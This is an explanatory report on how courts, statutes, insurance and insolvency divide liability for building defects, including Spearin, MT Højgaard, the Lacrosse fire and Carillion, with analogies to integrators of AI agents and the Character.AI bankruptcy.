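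The reform allows both single and divided responsibility. An owner can still sign one design-and-build contract, and one company can be both principal designer and principal contractor if it is competent to do both jobs. The law requires that somebody hold each job, and an outside body then checks the result. The gateways would not have covered Oxgangs, because it was a low school building and the system applies only in England.

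### The gateways in 2026

The new system has been slow. The Building Safety Regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks on a new higher-risk building and within eight on work to an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to more time. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) covers 403 second-gateway decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November.

| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time |
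|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to unsafe outside walls and similar work | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks |
| Refurbishment inside existing buildings | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks |
| NHS buildings | 21 | 86% | 20 weeks |

These figures are much better than those of a year earlier, when the regulator approved 32% of repair applications and took 44 weeks to process them. In August, Fire Safety Matters reported that the median time for applications in the regulator's Innovation Unit had fallen from 43 weeks to 22 (*"Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%" reports Building Safety Regulator*, 2026). There were still 1,687 live applications at the start of November, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026).

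The long waits themselves create a safety risk, because residents may be living behind dangerous cladding while the regulator considers the plans to remove it. Applicants cause part of the delay. The regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones, and slow answers to its questions add more time.

A higher approval rate could mean that designers have learned to show who checked what, which was the purpose of the reform. It could also mean that the regulator has become better at helping weak applications through, or less strict. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because they count decisions rather than the faults the regulator found. The regulator does plan to publish data on its enforcement work.

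There is even less evidence from the third gateway. By November, 24,689 homes were under construction, but no new building that had passed the second gateway had reached final assessment at the third. For other kinds of work, the regulator approved 31 applications at the third gateway and returned 11 as invalid for faults such as missing safety documents. After three years, some applicants still can't hand over a complete file at the end of a job, and it is too early to say whether the finished buildings are safer.

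### A single regulator, but not yet

Regulation was still divided among several bodies after dutyholders were named on each project. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first recommendation was to bring the regulation of buildings, construction products and the professions under one body. The government's housing ministry, MHCLG, accepted the inquiry's findings in February 2025 and consulted on the plan in its *Single construction regulator prospectus*, which described "decades of fragmentation" and weak accountability.

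The ministry published its response on 9 July 2026. According to the lawyer Tresham's summary, the government will legislate when parliamentary time allows and does not expect the new regulator to start work before 2028. The new regulator will be built around the Building Safety Regulator, which became a separate public body in January 2026, and will also regulate construction products.

However, it will not test or certify products. The government rejected that part of the recommendation because of possible conflicts of interest, according to the roofing contractors' federation NFRC (2026). That worry is reasonable, since a regulator that had certified a product would be slow to admit that the product was dangerous. But the misleading tests at Grenfell passed through private certification, so the government's separate reforms to the products market will have to deal with such tests. In February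 the government proposed a general safety requirement for products that no existing rules cover.

In May 2026 an independent panel recommended that clients should no longer choose the building control body that checks their projects. An independent system would allocate one according to the project's risk and the checkers' competence and capacity. The government agrees with the panel's principles but has not yet worked out the policy. It also plans to require building information that different organisations can find and reuse, which would extend the golden thread.

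Residents still have trouble finding out who is responsible. Citizens Advice, a charity that advises the public, told the consultation that agencies and ombudsmen frequently pass residents back and forth when something goes wrong. Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs* reports that a bill the government introduced in October 2026 would speed up the removal of flammable cladding, with criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs. Lawyers in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect the bill to put more pressure on owners and make it easier for them to recover the cost from other parties, but they also expect some of the biggest causes of delay to remain.

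## How courts divide or refuse to divide liability for building defects

The Grenfell inquiry could criticise every firm that worked on the tower, but it could not order any of them to pay. Courts can, and for more than a century owners and builders have asked them to decide who should pay for a defect. The answer depends on what each firm promised and which statutes apply. Some of the most important cases concern builders who had not been careless.

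### A sewer at the Brooklyn Navy Yard

The Spearin doctrine, the American rule that an owner is responsible to the builder for the drawings it supplies, is named after George Spearin. He agreed in 1905 to build a dry dock for the US Navy, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v Spearin* (1918). A brick sewer ran across the site, and the government's plans required him to move a section of it and specified the new position, dimensions and materials. He did so, and the government accepted the work.

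About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. Water backed up into the new section, burst it in several places and flooded the excavation. The cause was a dam inside a connecting sewer. The dam was not on any plans, and neither Spearin nor the officials in charge of the project knew about it. The officials knew that the sewers in the area sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin.

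Restoring the sewer would have cost about $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and for the danger of another flood. After fifteen months of investigation and correspondence, the Navy cancelled the contract. The Supreme Court held that the Navy had no right to cancel and upheld an award of $141,180.86, which covered the $81,180.86 Spearin had spent beyond what the government had paid him and the $60,000 profit he would have made.

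A builder who promises to do a job for a fixed price normally bears the cost of surprises, such as soft ground. The court held, however, that an owner who dictates the design implicitly warrants that it will work if the builder follows it. Spearin's contract required him to examine the site and check the plans, but the court read that as a duty to look for discrepancies, not to judge whether the sewer would be adequate.

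According to FindLaw's *The Applicability of the Spearin Doctrine*, the doctrine protects a builder only from loss caused entirely by defects in what the owner supplied, so a builder who also did poor work cannot rely on it in full.

### The loss that nobody has to reimburse

In Spearin, the government drew up the plans itself. Most owners instead hire an architect, who promises only ordinary care, so they owe the builder more than the architect owes them.

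Suppose an architect's drawings for a school leave out a drain that a careful architect could also have missed. Adding the drain after the builder has laid the floor costs $300,000 more than including it from the start, and the builder charges the owner this extra $300,000. Because the architect was not careless, the owner cannot recover the money from the architect and has to bear the loss.

Under design-build, the design-builder bears the $300,000 instead. It can recover the money from its architect only by proving that the architect was careless or by relying on a stronger promise in the architect's contract.

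Even then, The Zweig Letter's *Is there a doctrine in the house* warns public owners that they may keep some of the design risk if they specify criteria for the design-builder to rely on. If the owner of the school had given the design-builder too low a figure for rainwater, the design-builder could argue that the owner should pay for the bigger drain.

In the same way, a clinic that bought a finished agent but insisted on a particular database might take back some of the risk it had passed to the integrator.

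### The wrong number in the wind farm standard

British courts had to decide who is liable when a contractor promises a result and the client tells it to follow a standard that turns out to be wrong. In 2006 the energy company E.ON hired MT Højgaard to design, make and install 60 turbine foundations at Robin Rigg, an offshore wind farm in the Solway Firth. MT Højgaard finished in February 2009, and the foundations soon began to fail, according to the law firm Hugh James.

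Each foundation was a steel tube in the seabed with a second piece, called the transition piece, grouted to its top. The grouted joint slipped. E.ON had required the foundations to comply with J101, an international design standard published by an independent certification agency. A value in one of J101's formulas was wrong by a factor of about ten, so designers who used the formula greatly overestimated the strength of the joint. The error was discovered only when a similar failure at a Dutch wind farm prompted a review.

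E.ON and MT Højgaard agreed to repair the foundations straight away and argue later about who should pay the €26.25 million bill. Three courts then considered the contract:

- The trial judge held that MT Højgaard had not been negligent but still had to pay, because it had promised foundations that were fit for their purpose, as Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose* explains.
- The Court of Appeal disagreed. It thought that MT Højgaard had promised only reasonable skill and care, which it had used, according to HFW's *A Supreme judgment that’s fit for purpose* (2017).
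- In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision.

The Supreme Court relied on E.ON's technical requirement that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of twenty years in every aspect without planned replacement". MT Højgaard argued that this could not override the requirement to follow J101. The judges replied that the technical requirements set only minimum standards and made the contractor responsible for identifying where it needed to exceed them. They said that a contractor that agrees both to meet a target and to follow a design that cannot meet it generally takes the risk, even if the customer specified or approved the design.

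The builders' different promises help explain why this result looks like the opposite of Spearin. Spearin had no say in the design and promised only to build the sewer he was shown. MT Højgaard did the design itself and promised how long the result would last. It was also free to do more than J101 required, and the contract let it decide whether to put shear keys, ridges that help the grout grip, into the joint. According to the case note *MT Hojgaard As v EON Climate and Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*, shear keys would apparently have prevented the failure.

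### What the standard has in common with a faulty model

Of the leading building cases, E.ON's is the closest to the position of an integrator that relies on a faulty model. J101 came from outside the project, the industry trusted it, and a careful contractor could use it without noticing the mistake. The error affected every joint built to the formula, just as a flaw in a model can affect every product built on it. E.ON could easily claim only against the contractor that had used the standard.

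Suppose a clinic's contract requires the integrator to use a named model and to ensure that the agent sends pharmacies the dose on the patient's current prescription. The model misreads some doses because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have found. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, the integrator would probably have to compensate the clinic, even though the clinic chose the model. The integrator could have gone beyond the minimum, for example by adding an alert whenever a dose changed, much as MT Højgaard could have added shear keys.

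The comparison is limited because the court was interpreting one contract and said that each case depends on its own facts. An integrator that promised only to take reasonable care, and did so, would be in the position the Court of Appeal thought MT Højgaard was in, and would owe the clinic nothing. The ruling also concerns what a contractor owes its client, so a patient who had no contract with the integrator would need a different basis for her claim.

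### The Lacrosse tower fire

Shortly after midnight on 25 November 2014, a resident of the Lacrosse apartment tower in Melbourne left a cigarette in a plastic container on his eighth-floor balcony. It started a fire that spread to the outside wall, reaching level 14 by 2.29 a.m. and the roof six minutes later. About 400 people got out unhurt. The wall was covered in panels with a polyethylene core, the kind of plastic that burned at Grenfell Tower less than three years later.

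The owners sued the builder, LU Simon, in March 2016, and the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal gave its reasons in VCAT (2019). LU Simon had a design-and-construct contract. The developer had hired the architect, the fire engineer and the building surveyor, who checks plans against the building code, and later transferred their contracts to LU Simon. All three consultants then answered to the builder, whereas at Grenfell the fire engineer had stayed with the client.

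Victorian law adds certain warranties to contracts to build homes, including that the materials are suitable and the work complies with the law. Builders cannot contract out of them. The panels did not comply with the building code, so the builder, LU Simon, was liable, and it hardly disputed this.

The tribunal also found that LU Simon had not been careless, and the judge remarked that not every error is negligent. LU Simon did not know that the panels were a fire risk, had built what the architect specified, and had hired experts to cover the gaps in its own knowledge.

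### Why the owners did not mention carelessness

The owners had good reason not to accuse LU Simon of carelessness. Since the early 2000s, Australian states have replaced joint and several liability with proportionate liability for many claims. In Victoria the change applies to claims for financial loss or property damage "arising from a failure to take reasonable care". If the owners had sued for carelessness, LU Simon could have asked the tribunal to reduce the damages it owed by the shares of everyone else at fault, and the owners would have had to pursue the others themselves.

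Clarke explains in *Proportionate Liability Update* that the owners therefore relied only on warranties that a builder can break without being careless. They wanted a judgment for the whole loss against one large, solvent company. As a fallback, they would adopt LU Simon's allegations against the consultants as their own if the tribunal decided that the claim had to be divided.

The plan worked, and LU Simon then made its own claims against the consultants. Those claims did rest on carelessness, so the tribunal divided the loss. In 2021 the Court of Appeal changed the division slightly.

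| Party | Share in 2019 | Share after the 2021 appeal | Share of the first A$5.75 million, after the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engineer | 39% | 42% | A$2.41 million |
| Building surveyor | 33% | 30% | A$1.72 million |
| Architect | 25% | 25% | A$1.44 million |
| Smoker | 3% | 3% | A$0.17 million |

The fire engineer had the largest share because it was the only professional that knew these panels did not comply and were dangerous. The judge thought it could have prevented the fire's spread with an email or a question at a design meeting. The surveyor had approved the panels mainly because it had approved similar ones before, and it had not asked the fire engineer about them. The architect had strong views about using a safer panel but did not follow them through.

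The tribunal set these shares by comparing how far each firm fell below a reasonable standard and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. In the prescription case, a similar comparison might raise the database company's share, since it knew its figures were daily totals. Its share would also depend heavily on whether it knew that an agent was reading them as tablet strengths.

### Six and a half years

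The smoker took no part in the case and nobody sought a judgment against him, so LU Simon had to bear his 3% share. It also risked having to cover some or all of a consultant's share if the consultant could not pay or had a contract that capped its liability. Corrs Chambers Westgarth (2019) points out that a builder in this position has to cover whatever it cannot collect.

This form of recourse is harsher on the party that paid than the American one. In the earlier example, in which the clinic paid the patient in full and the fine-tuner was bankrupt, the American rule left the clinic $25,000 out of pocket. If each of the others owed the clinic only its own share, the clinic would recover $140,000 and lose $60,000. Victoria's rule does not cover personal injury, but it could limit recovery in the same way for an integrator suing its suppliers over a purely financial loss.

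Although the owners had one defendant, who barely contested liability, they waited almost three years for a decision. The hearing took 22 days and the documents filled 91 volumes, largely because the tribunal also had to decide the consultants' shares of the liability in the same case. In February 2019 it awarded the owners A$5.75 million and left at least A$6.8 million of their claim unresolved, mostly the cost of replacing the rest of the cladding. The consultants' appeal lasted until May 2021, six and a half years after the fire.

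On appeal, two of the consultants argued that a claim should count as one about carelessness if the facts showed carelessness, whatever the owners had pleaded. The Court of Appeal rejected this and held that how a claimant frames the claim is essential. The surveyor won on one small point, because the court found that its failure to query a gap in the fire engineer's report had made no difference. The fire engineer already knew what the panels were. Barry Nilsson's *Court of Appeal reapportions liability for Lacrosse apartment tower fire* (2021) gives this as the reason the court changed the shares of liability.

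According to Holding Redlich (2021), insurers responded to the case by raising premiums for building professionals, excluding some risks and withdrawing some cover. In a later Victorian dispute described by Lander & Rogers, an owner tried to extend the ruling by arguing that an architect could not reduce its own share by blaming the builder, since the owner's claims against the builder did not involve carelessness. If courts accepted that argument, an owner could collect in full from either a careless architect or a careful builder.

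### New South Wales closes the exit

The neighbouring state of New South Wales took a different approach after serious defects in new apartment blocks, including Sydney's Opal and Mascot Towers, damaged public confidence. The High Court of Australia had earlier made it hard for apartment owners to sue builders in negligence for the cost of repairing defects. The Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020 made such claims easier by requiring anyone who carries out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid financial loss from defects. This duty is also owed to later owners.

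The High Court considered the duty in a case that the owners of an apartment block brought against the builder, Pafburn, and the developer, Madarina, which had hired Pafburn to design and construct the block. The owners had run out of time to use the state's home-building warranties, so they relied on the new duty. Pafburn and Madarina argued that the state's proportionate liability rules applied because the duty is one of reasonable care. They named several others they said were also to blame, including subcontractors and the local council.

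In *Pafburn Pty Ltd & Anor v The Owners* (2024), the High Court ruled against them by four judges to three. The majority reached its conclusion in these steps:

1. Section 37 of the 2020 Act creates the duty of care, and section 39 makes it non-delegable. A builder cannot discharge it just by choosing a competent subcontractor.
2. Section 41(3) makes these provisions subject to the state's older Civil Liability Act, which also contains the rules on proportionate liability. Pafburn and Madarina took this to mean that the loss could be divided.
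3. The older Act also contains section 5Q, under which a person who breaches a non-delegable duty is liable as if vicariously liable for whoever was entrusted with the work. Vicarious liability is the kind that an employer has for an employee's mistakes.
4. The builder and the developer were each responsible for the whole building, so each was liable for carelessness in any part of the work. They could not reduce that liability by pointing to the people they had entrusted with it.

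Madarina and Pafburn argued that someone who supervises work should be liable only for poor supervision. The majority held instead that a person who supervises the laying of foundations is liable for defects in them.

The three dissenting judges thought this stretched the Act too far. Bell reports in *Statutory duties of care for construction work* that they objected to turning a duty to take care into a duty to make sure that subcontractors take care. They found it odd that a main contractor with no expertise in a specialist trade could be personally liable, perhaps even criminally, for the mistakes of a specialist it had reasonably chosen. The objection is serious, and it resembles the complaint that an integrator should not be liable for a model it cannot inspect. The majority answered, in effect, that a builder can choose its subcontractors and the terms on which it hires them, while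 the buyer of a flat can do neither.

### What Pafburn leaves open

The High Court decided only which defences Pafburn and Madarina could use. The case went back to the state's Supreme Court, where the owners still had to prove that someone's carelessness had caused the defects. Kennedys' *High Court of Australia hands down landmark judgment* adds that the builder and developer can bring their own claims against others, subject to time limits of two or four years.

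The law is less clear for subcontractors and consultants. Stevenson, Clohesy and Knight, lawyers who advise insurers, think an engineer could still ask a court to reduce its share of liability by naming the builder as also responsible, because the engineer's duty covers only the design and it never entrusted the building work to anyone. A plumber would be liable for all the defects in the plumbing, but not for a leaking roof. They admit that others will disagree, and advise subcontractors to plead proportionate liability and also bring claims against other firms, which makes lawsuits more expensive.

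Applied to the prescription agent, this would make the integrator liable for carelessness anywhere in the agent it assembled. The database company would be liable for its database, but might reduce its share by showing that the integrator had misused the figures.

In *Kazzi v KR Properties Global*, the New South Wales Court of Appeal held the sole director of a building company personally liable for how he had supervised the work, so a builder cannot always avoid the duty by trading through a company. At the time of the Pafburn ruling, the state was preparing a Building Bill to replace the 2020 Act, and Kennedys hoped it would define more clearly who "carries out" construction work. Victoria was reviewing its own building laws, and Bell thought the New South Wales experiment would offer it useful lessons.

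### Who pays, who is short and who has to prove it

| Case | Who pays first | Who bears the share of someone absent | Who has to prove fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearin | The owner, for the builder's losses | The owner | The owner, if it wants to recover from its designer |
| MT Højgaard | The contractor | The contractor | Nobody, because the contractor promised a result |
| Lacrosse | The builder | The builder | The builder, against its consultants |
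| Pafburn | The builder or the developer | The builder or the developer | The owners must prove that somebody was careless; the builder and developer must prove their claims against others |

Under Lacrosse and Pafburn, the owners can collect everything from the builder, but they must prove different things. The difference matters most when everyone has been careful. E.ON recovered its €26.25 million from a contractor that had not been negligent. Under the New South Wales duty alone, it would probably have recovered nothing, because no one who worked on the foundations had been careless. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a flaw that neither the developer nor the integrator could reasonably have found.

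Statutes in Victoria and New South Wales impose duties that a builder cannot remove by contract. MT Højgaard, by contrast, was liable because of a promise it could have declined to make. Sellers of software to clinics are mostly in MT Højgaard's position, since outside product liability law the contract largely decides what they owe a business customer. An integrator could advertise an agent as a complete solution but promise in the small print only to use reasonable care. The clinic would then have one firm to sue, but it would have to prove what that firm did wrong.

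## What happens when the responsible party cannot pay

E.ON's claim against MT Højgaard was worth €26.25 million only because the contractor was still in business. A single responsible firm protects its client only while it can pay, and building contractors often take on large risks with little money in reserve. If a contractor becomes insolvent, the client can end up bearing the risk it paid the contractor to take.

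### Carillion's two hospitals

Carillion, a British construction and services company with about 45,000 employees, declared insolvency on 15 January 2018, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018). It was then building two hospitals under the private finance model that Edinburgh had used for its schools. For each hospital, a National Health Service (NHS) trust had a contract with a project company owned by investors, which had hired Carillion.

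The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the rescue of Carillion's PFI hospital contracts* (2020) covers two hospitals, the Royal Liverpool and the Midland Metropolitan. The Royal Liverpool, with 646 beds, should have opened in June 2017, but by January 2020 it was forecast to be completed in autumn 2022. The Midland Metropolitan, with 669 beds, was nearly four years late, according to Health Estate Journal's *Delays and increased costs at former Carillion projects*.

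After Carillion failed, the project companies still owed the trusts finished hospitals under their contracts. But the companies could not afford to finish the work without Carillion, according to Local Government Lawyer's *NAO releases report on investigation into rescue of Carillion’s PFI hospital contracts*. Such companies usually hold no significant reserves.

The government refused to bail out the two schemes because that would have suggested that taxpayers would rescue any private finance project in trouble. The refusal left most of the loss with the parties that had agreed in their contracts to bear it. The National Audit Office found that Carillion and the private investors had borne most of the extra construction costs so far. The investors lost at least £600 million, and the cost of building and running the Royal Liverpool rose from £746 million to £1,063 million, according to Scottish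 Financial News' *England: Investors lose at least £600m on Carillion PFI hospital contracts*.

Some of the cost reached the public. The government backed a £42 million payment to the Liverpool project company to end its contract. Dunton (2020), in *DHSC ‘needlessly’ paid £42m to end Carillion hospital PFI contract*, reports that the auditors thought a better estimate of the cost of finishing the hospital would have made the payment unnecessary. Officials had agreed the deal before they knew how bad the construction faults were.

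Patients and staff bore the entire delay. The old Liverpool hospital was being replaced partly because its poor condition put services at risk, and the NHS had to keep using it until the new one opened in October 2022. The Midland Metropolitan did not open until October 2024. Sasse, in *Carillion’s failed hospitals show need for outsourcing reform*, blames the wait on avoidable failures in government outsourcing.

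The financial risk stayed mostly with the investors because they had already put their own money into the hospitals and could not take it out. A clinic that buys an agent from a start-up has no such investors behind its contract.

### Westinghouse and its parent company

Westinghouse, an American reactor maker owned by Toshiba, was building four nuclear reactors, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. It had accepted largely fixed prices, so it had to cover most of the cost overruns. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2017.

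The fixed price helped cause the contractor's failure, and that failure made the fixed price worthless to the client. A contractor can promise to bear any cost overrun, but it can pay only up to the limit of its assets, which the client does not always know.

At the owners' request, Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, had guaranteed its obligations up to about $3.7 billion for Vogtle and $2.2 billion for Summer. Toshiba paid, although the losses nearly destroyed it. The guarantees did not cover all the costs. The owners of Summer abandoned the project in July 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and their customers went on paying for reactors that never produced electricity. Vogtle's two new reactors were completed, and the second started commercial operation in 2024. They cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion, so Toshiba's guarantee covered less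 than a quarter of the overrun.

### Repair first, argue later

France requires insurance so that compensation does not depend on builders staying solvent. Under rules that took their present form in 1978, everyone who contracts with the owner to design or build is presumed liable for ten years for defects that threaten the building's solidity or make it unfit for its purpose. A builder can avoid liability only by proving an outside cause. Each builder must insure this liability, and the owner must buy a separate policy, called *dommages-ouvrage*, before work begins.

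If a roof starts to leak in the sixth year, the owner claims on the second policy, which passes to anyone who buys the building. The insurer has 60 days to decide whether the policy covers the defect and normally 90 days to offer money for the repair. It then seeks reimbursement from the insurers of the architect and the roofer, who can dispute fault while another roofer makes the repair. At Lacrosse, the owners had one solvent defendant and still waited more than four years for their first award.

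The French system also leaves some owners unprotected. The owner's policy commonly costs a few per cent of the price of a small project, and people who build a home for themselves often go without it, since they are exempt from the criminal penalties for not buying it. In the years after 2016, several insurers based elsewhere in Europe that had sold this cover in France became insolvent, leaving French owners and builders with policies worth little. France has since extended a national guarantee fund to protect some of those owners.

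A similar policy for the prescription agent would pay the patient within a few months and leave the insurer to recover the money from the five firms. It would have to cover injuries to people, whereas the French policy pays only to repair the building. The insurer would also need to reassess the risk and charge for it every year, because an agent changes with every update, while a builder finishes its work before the ten years begin.

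### What AI suppliers promise

An integrator that pays a patient in full can recover from its suppliers only what they have agreed to owe. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. They excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, and they did not warrant that the model's answers would be accurate. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

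Both companies also promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringed copyright. The promise had exceptions, for example where the infringement came from combining the output with another company's product. Neither made a similar promise about bodily injury.

Suppose the integrator with 400 clinics pays the developer three cents for each of its two million annual renewals, or $60,000 a year. A flaw in the model then causes ten injuries that cost $2 million in total, and the developer is wholly to blame. With a cap like the ones above, the integrator recovers $60,000 and bears the other $1.94 million. That loss would make a start-up with $200,000 in assets insolvent.

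If the integrator becomes insolvent before paying the patient, its right to recover money from its suppliers may not help her much. Suppose it owes her $200,000, owes its landlord, cloud provider and other creditors $1.8 million, and has $200,000 left. If all the creditors rank equally, each gets ten cents on the dollar, and she receives $20,000. If the suppliers' contracts also require them to pay the integrator $120,000 towards her injury, that money is normally shared among all the creditors too. She then receives $32,000, and the other creditors get most of a payment that the suppliers owe only because she was hurt.

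Integrators are also exposed to failures among their suppliers. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, describes companies as potentially vulnerable to bankruptcy if they have exaggerated their AI to attract investors, or if they depend on AI infrastructure that they may not fully own or control. Many integrators depend on such infrastructure.

### What insurers exclude and what they offer

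A firm's general liability policy may not fill the gap, because insurers have begun to exclude AI from such policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let an insurer exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. An integrator's policy may therefore cover a customer who slips on its office floor but not a patient who takes the wrong dose because of an AI agent.

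Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Insurers usually assess the system before issuing such a policy, which should help them charge careful firms less. Doctronic's malpractice insurance in Utah, a third type, treats the agent's work as a form of medical practice.

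The wording of a policy also determines whether it covers claims made after the firm fails. An "occurrence" policy covers an injury that happened during the policy year, even if the patient claims three years later. A "claims-made" policy generally covers her only if she claims while the policy is running. If the integrator goes bankrupt and stops paying premiums, a patient who has not yet connected her fall to the wrong dose may have no insurer to claim against, unless someone has paid to extend the reporting period.

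### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. For most of its history the company trained its own models, built the app and ran it, so it was developer, integrator and deployer at once. It seemed that an injured person could easily identify the responsible party.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four brought by other families in New York, Colorado and Texas, the television station KEYT reported. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The parties had 90 days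 to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) notes that Garcia's case was also settled and dismissed in October.

Character.AI said in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarizes the filings and Koebler's reporting, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits from January to August 2026. Its revenue had never exceeded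 $5.3 million a month.

| Date | What the company was worth or was losing |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Valued at $1 billion after raising $150 million |
| August 2026 | Losing $8–9 million a month |
| October 2026 | Assets of $50–100 million, according to its bankruptcy filing |
| December 2026 | Winning bids of over $32 million for the platform and $20 million for a licence to its technology |

A firm can therefore pass any reasonable financial test when it launches a product and fail the same test three years later. Character.AI had also lost much of what made it valuable by the time it filed for bankruptcy. Its founders went back to Google in 2024 under a deal worth about $2.7 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. Its next chief executive, Karandeep Anand, joined Disney in September 2026, and Disney had also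 hired other Character.AI staff, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story published by Egypt Independent.

### The auction and the claims

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's platform, and Disney won a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part of the winning bid for the platform was $24.7 million. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. Together, the two bids would cover about six months of Character.ai's recent losses.

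The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This is usual in American bankruptcies. The buyer takes the app and the brand without the old debts, and people with claims against the company seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it read about how the company would treat the lawsuits.

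A parent whose child was harmed but who has not yet sued is in the worst position. The app will probably continue under the same name, but she may be unable to claim against the firm that runs it. She may also need the chat records as evidence. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but it is unclear who will keep the records or for how long.

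Most of the public argument about the sale has concerned privacy. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed the sale of user data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because a buyer might otherwise profit from data the company had no right to use.

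Bankruptcy normally also stops pending lawsuits against the bankrupt company. In May 2026 a New York judge halted voice actors' lawsuit against Lovo, an AI voice start-up, when the company filed for liquidation just before a hearing. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Even if the actors win, that is roughly the most they can hope to collect from the company.

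### Google as the second defendant

The families who settled had also sued Google, which could certainly pay. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case refused to dismiss most of the claims, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that Google could be liable under product liability law if Garcia proved, as she alleged, that the app was built on Google's technology and infrastructure and that Google had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted, partly because Google's staff had raised concerns about the technology before Character.AI existed.

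Google denied making the app or "any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Because the case settled, no court will decide who was right. The terms are secret, so nobody outside the settlement knows how much of the money came from Google, but the families did not have to depend on a company that was losing $8 million a month.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable for what others build on its model. Developers might then stop letting outside firms build on their models, leaving the market to a few large companies. The ruling is narrower than that, because it rests on allegations that Google took an active part in the integration. Most developers sell access to a model through a standard interface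 and have never met the integrator's engineers.

For the same reason, the case is a poor guide to what would happen to the patient. Google was in court because of its unusual history with one start-up. The developer of the prescription agent's model would say that it sold the integrator the same service it sold everyone else.

### Who should stand behind the integrator

The simplest safeguard is to require integrators to hold a minimum amount of capital. Carillion's hospitals suggest that this can work, because investors had committed their money before the failure and it absorbed much of the loss. But Character.AI raised $150 million in new investment and spent it on running the business, so the required capital would have to sit in a separate account that the firm could not use. Small firms would find that expensive. An integrator that expects $2 million in injury costs a year might need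 to set aside $4 million to cover a bad year, which is more than its whole product earns.

Compulsory insurance costs less because it pools the risk of many firms. France has run such a system for nearly fifty years, and most countries require it of drivers. For it to work, the policy would have to cover claims made after the firm had closed, the patient would need a right to claim directly from the insurer, and a fund would have to pay when the firm had bought no cover or the insurer had failed. The larger obstacle is that insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies, so integrators who were legally required to insure might find cover unavailable or very expensive. Insurers would probably respond to the new demand by covering low-risk agents. But some integrators of agents that prescribe drugs would have to leave the market until insurers had enough claims data to set a price, though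 that may be the right result if nobody knows how often those agents hurt people.

Parent guarantees suit integrators that belong to a larger group, which most start-ups do not. Toshiba's guarantees were worth billions to the reactor owners, but the owners had to ask for them before signing, and the amounts were capped. A hospital chain buying from a large software group's subsidiary could insist on a guarantee, but a single clinic would have little chance of getting one.

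The last option is to make the developer pay whatever the integrator cannot. This goes further than the joint liability in the EU's product liability directive, which makes a component maker liable only if its component was defective. Suppose that in the prescription case, where the developer was 10% to blame, the integrator faces $2 million in claims and has $1 million of insurance and $200,000 in assets. The developer would owe the remaining $800,000, mostly for mistakes that others made.

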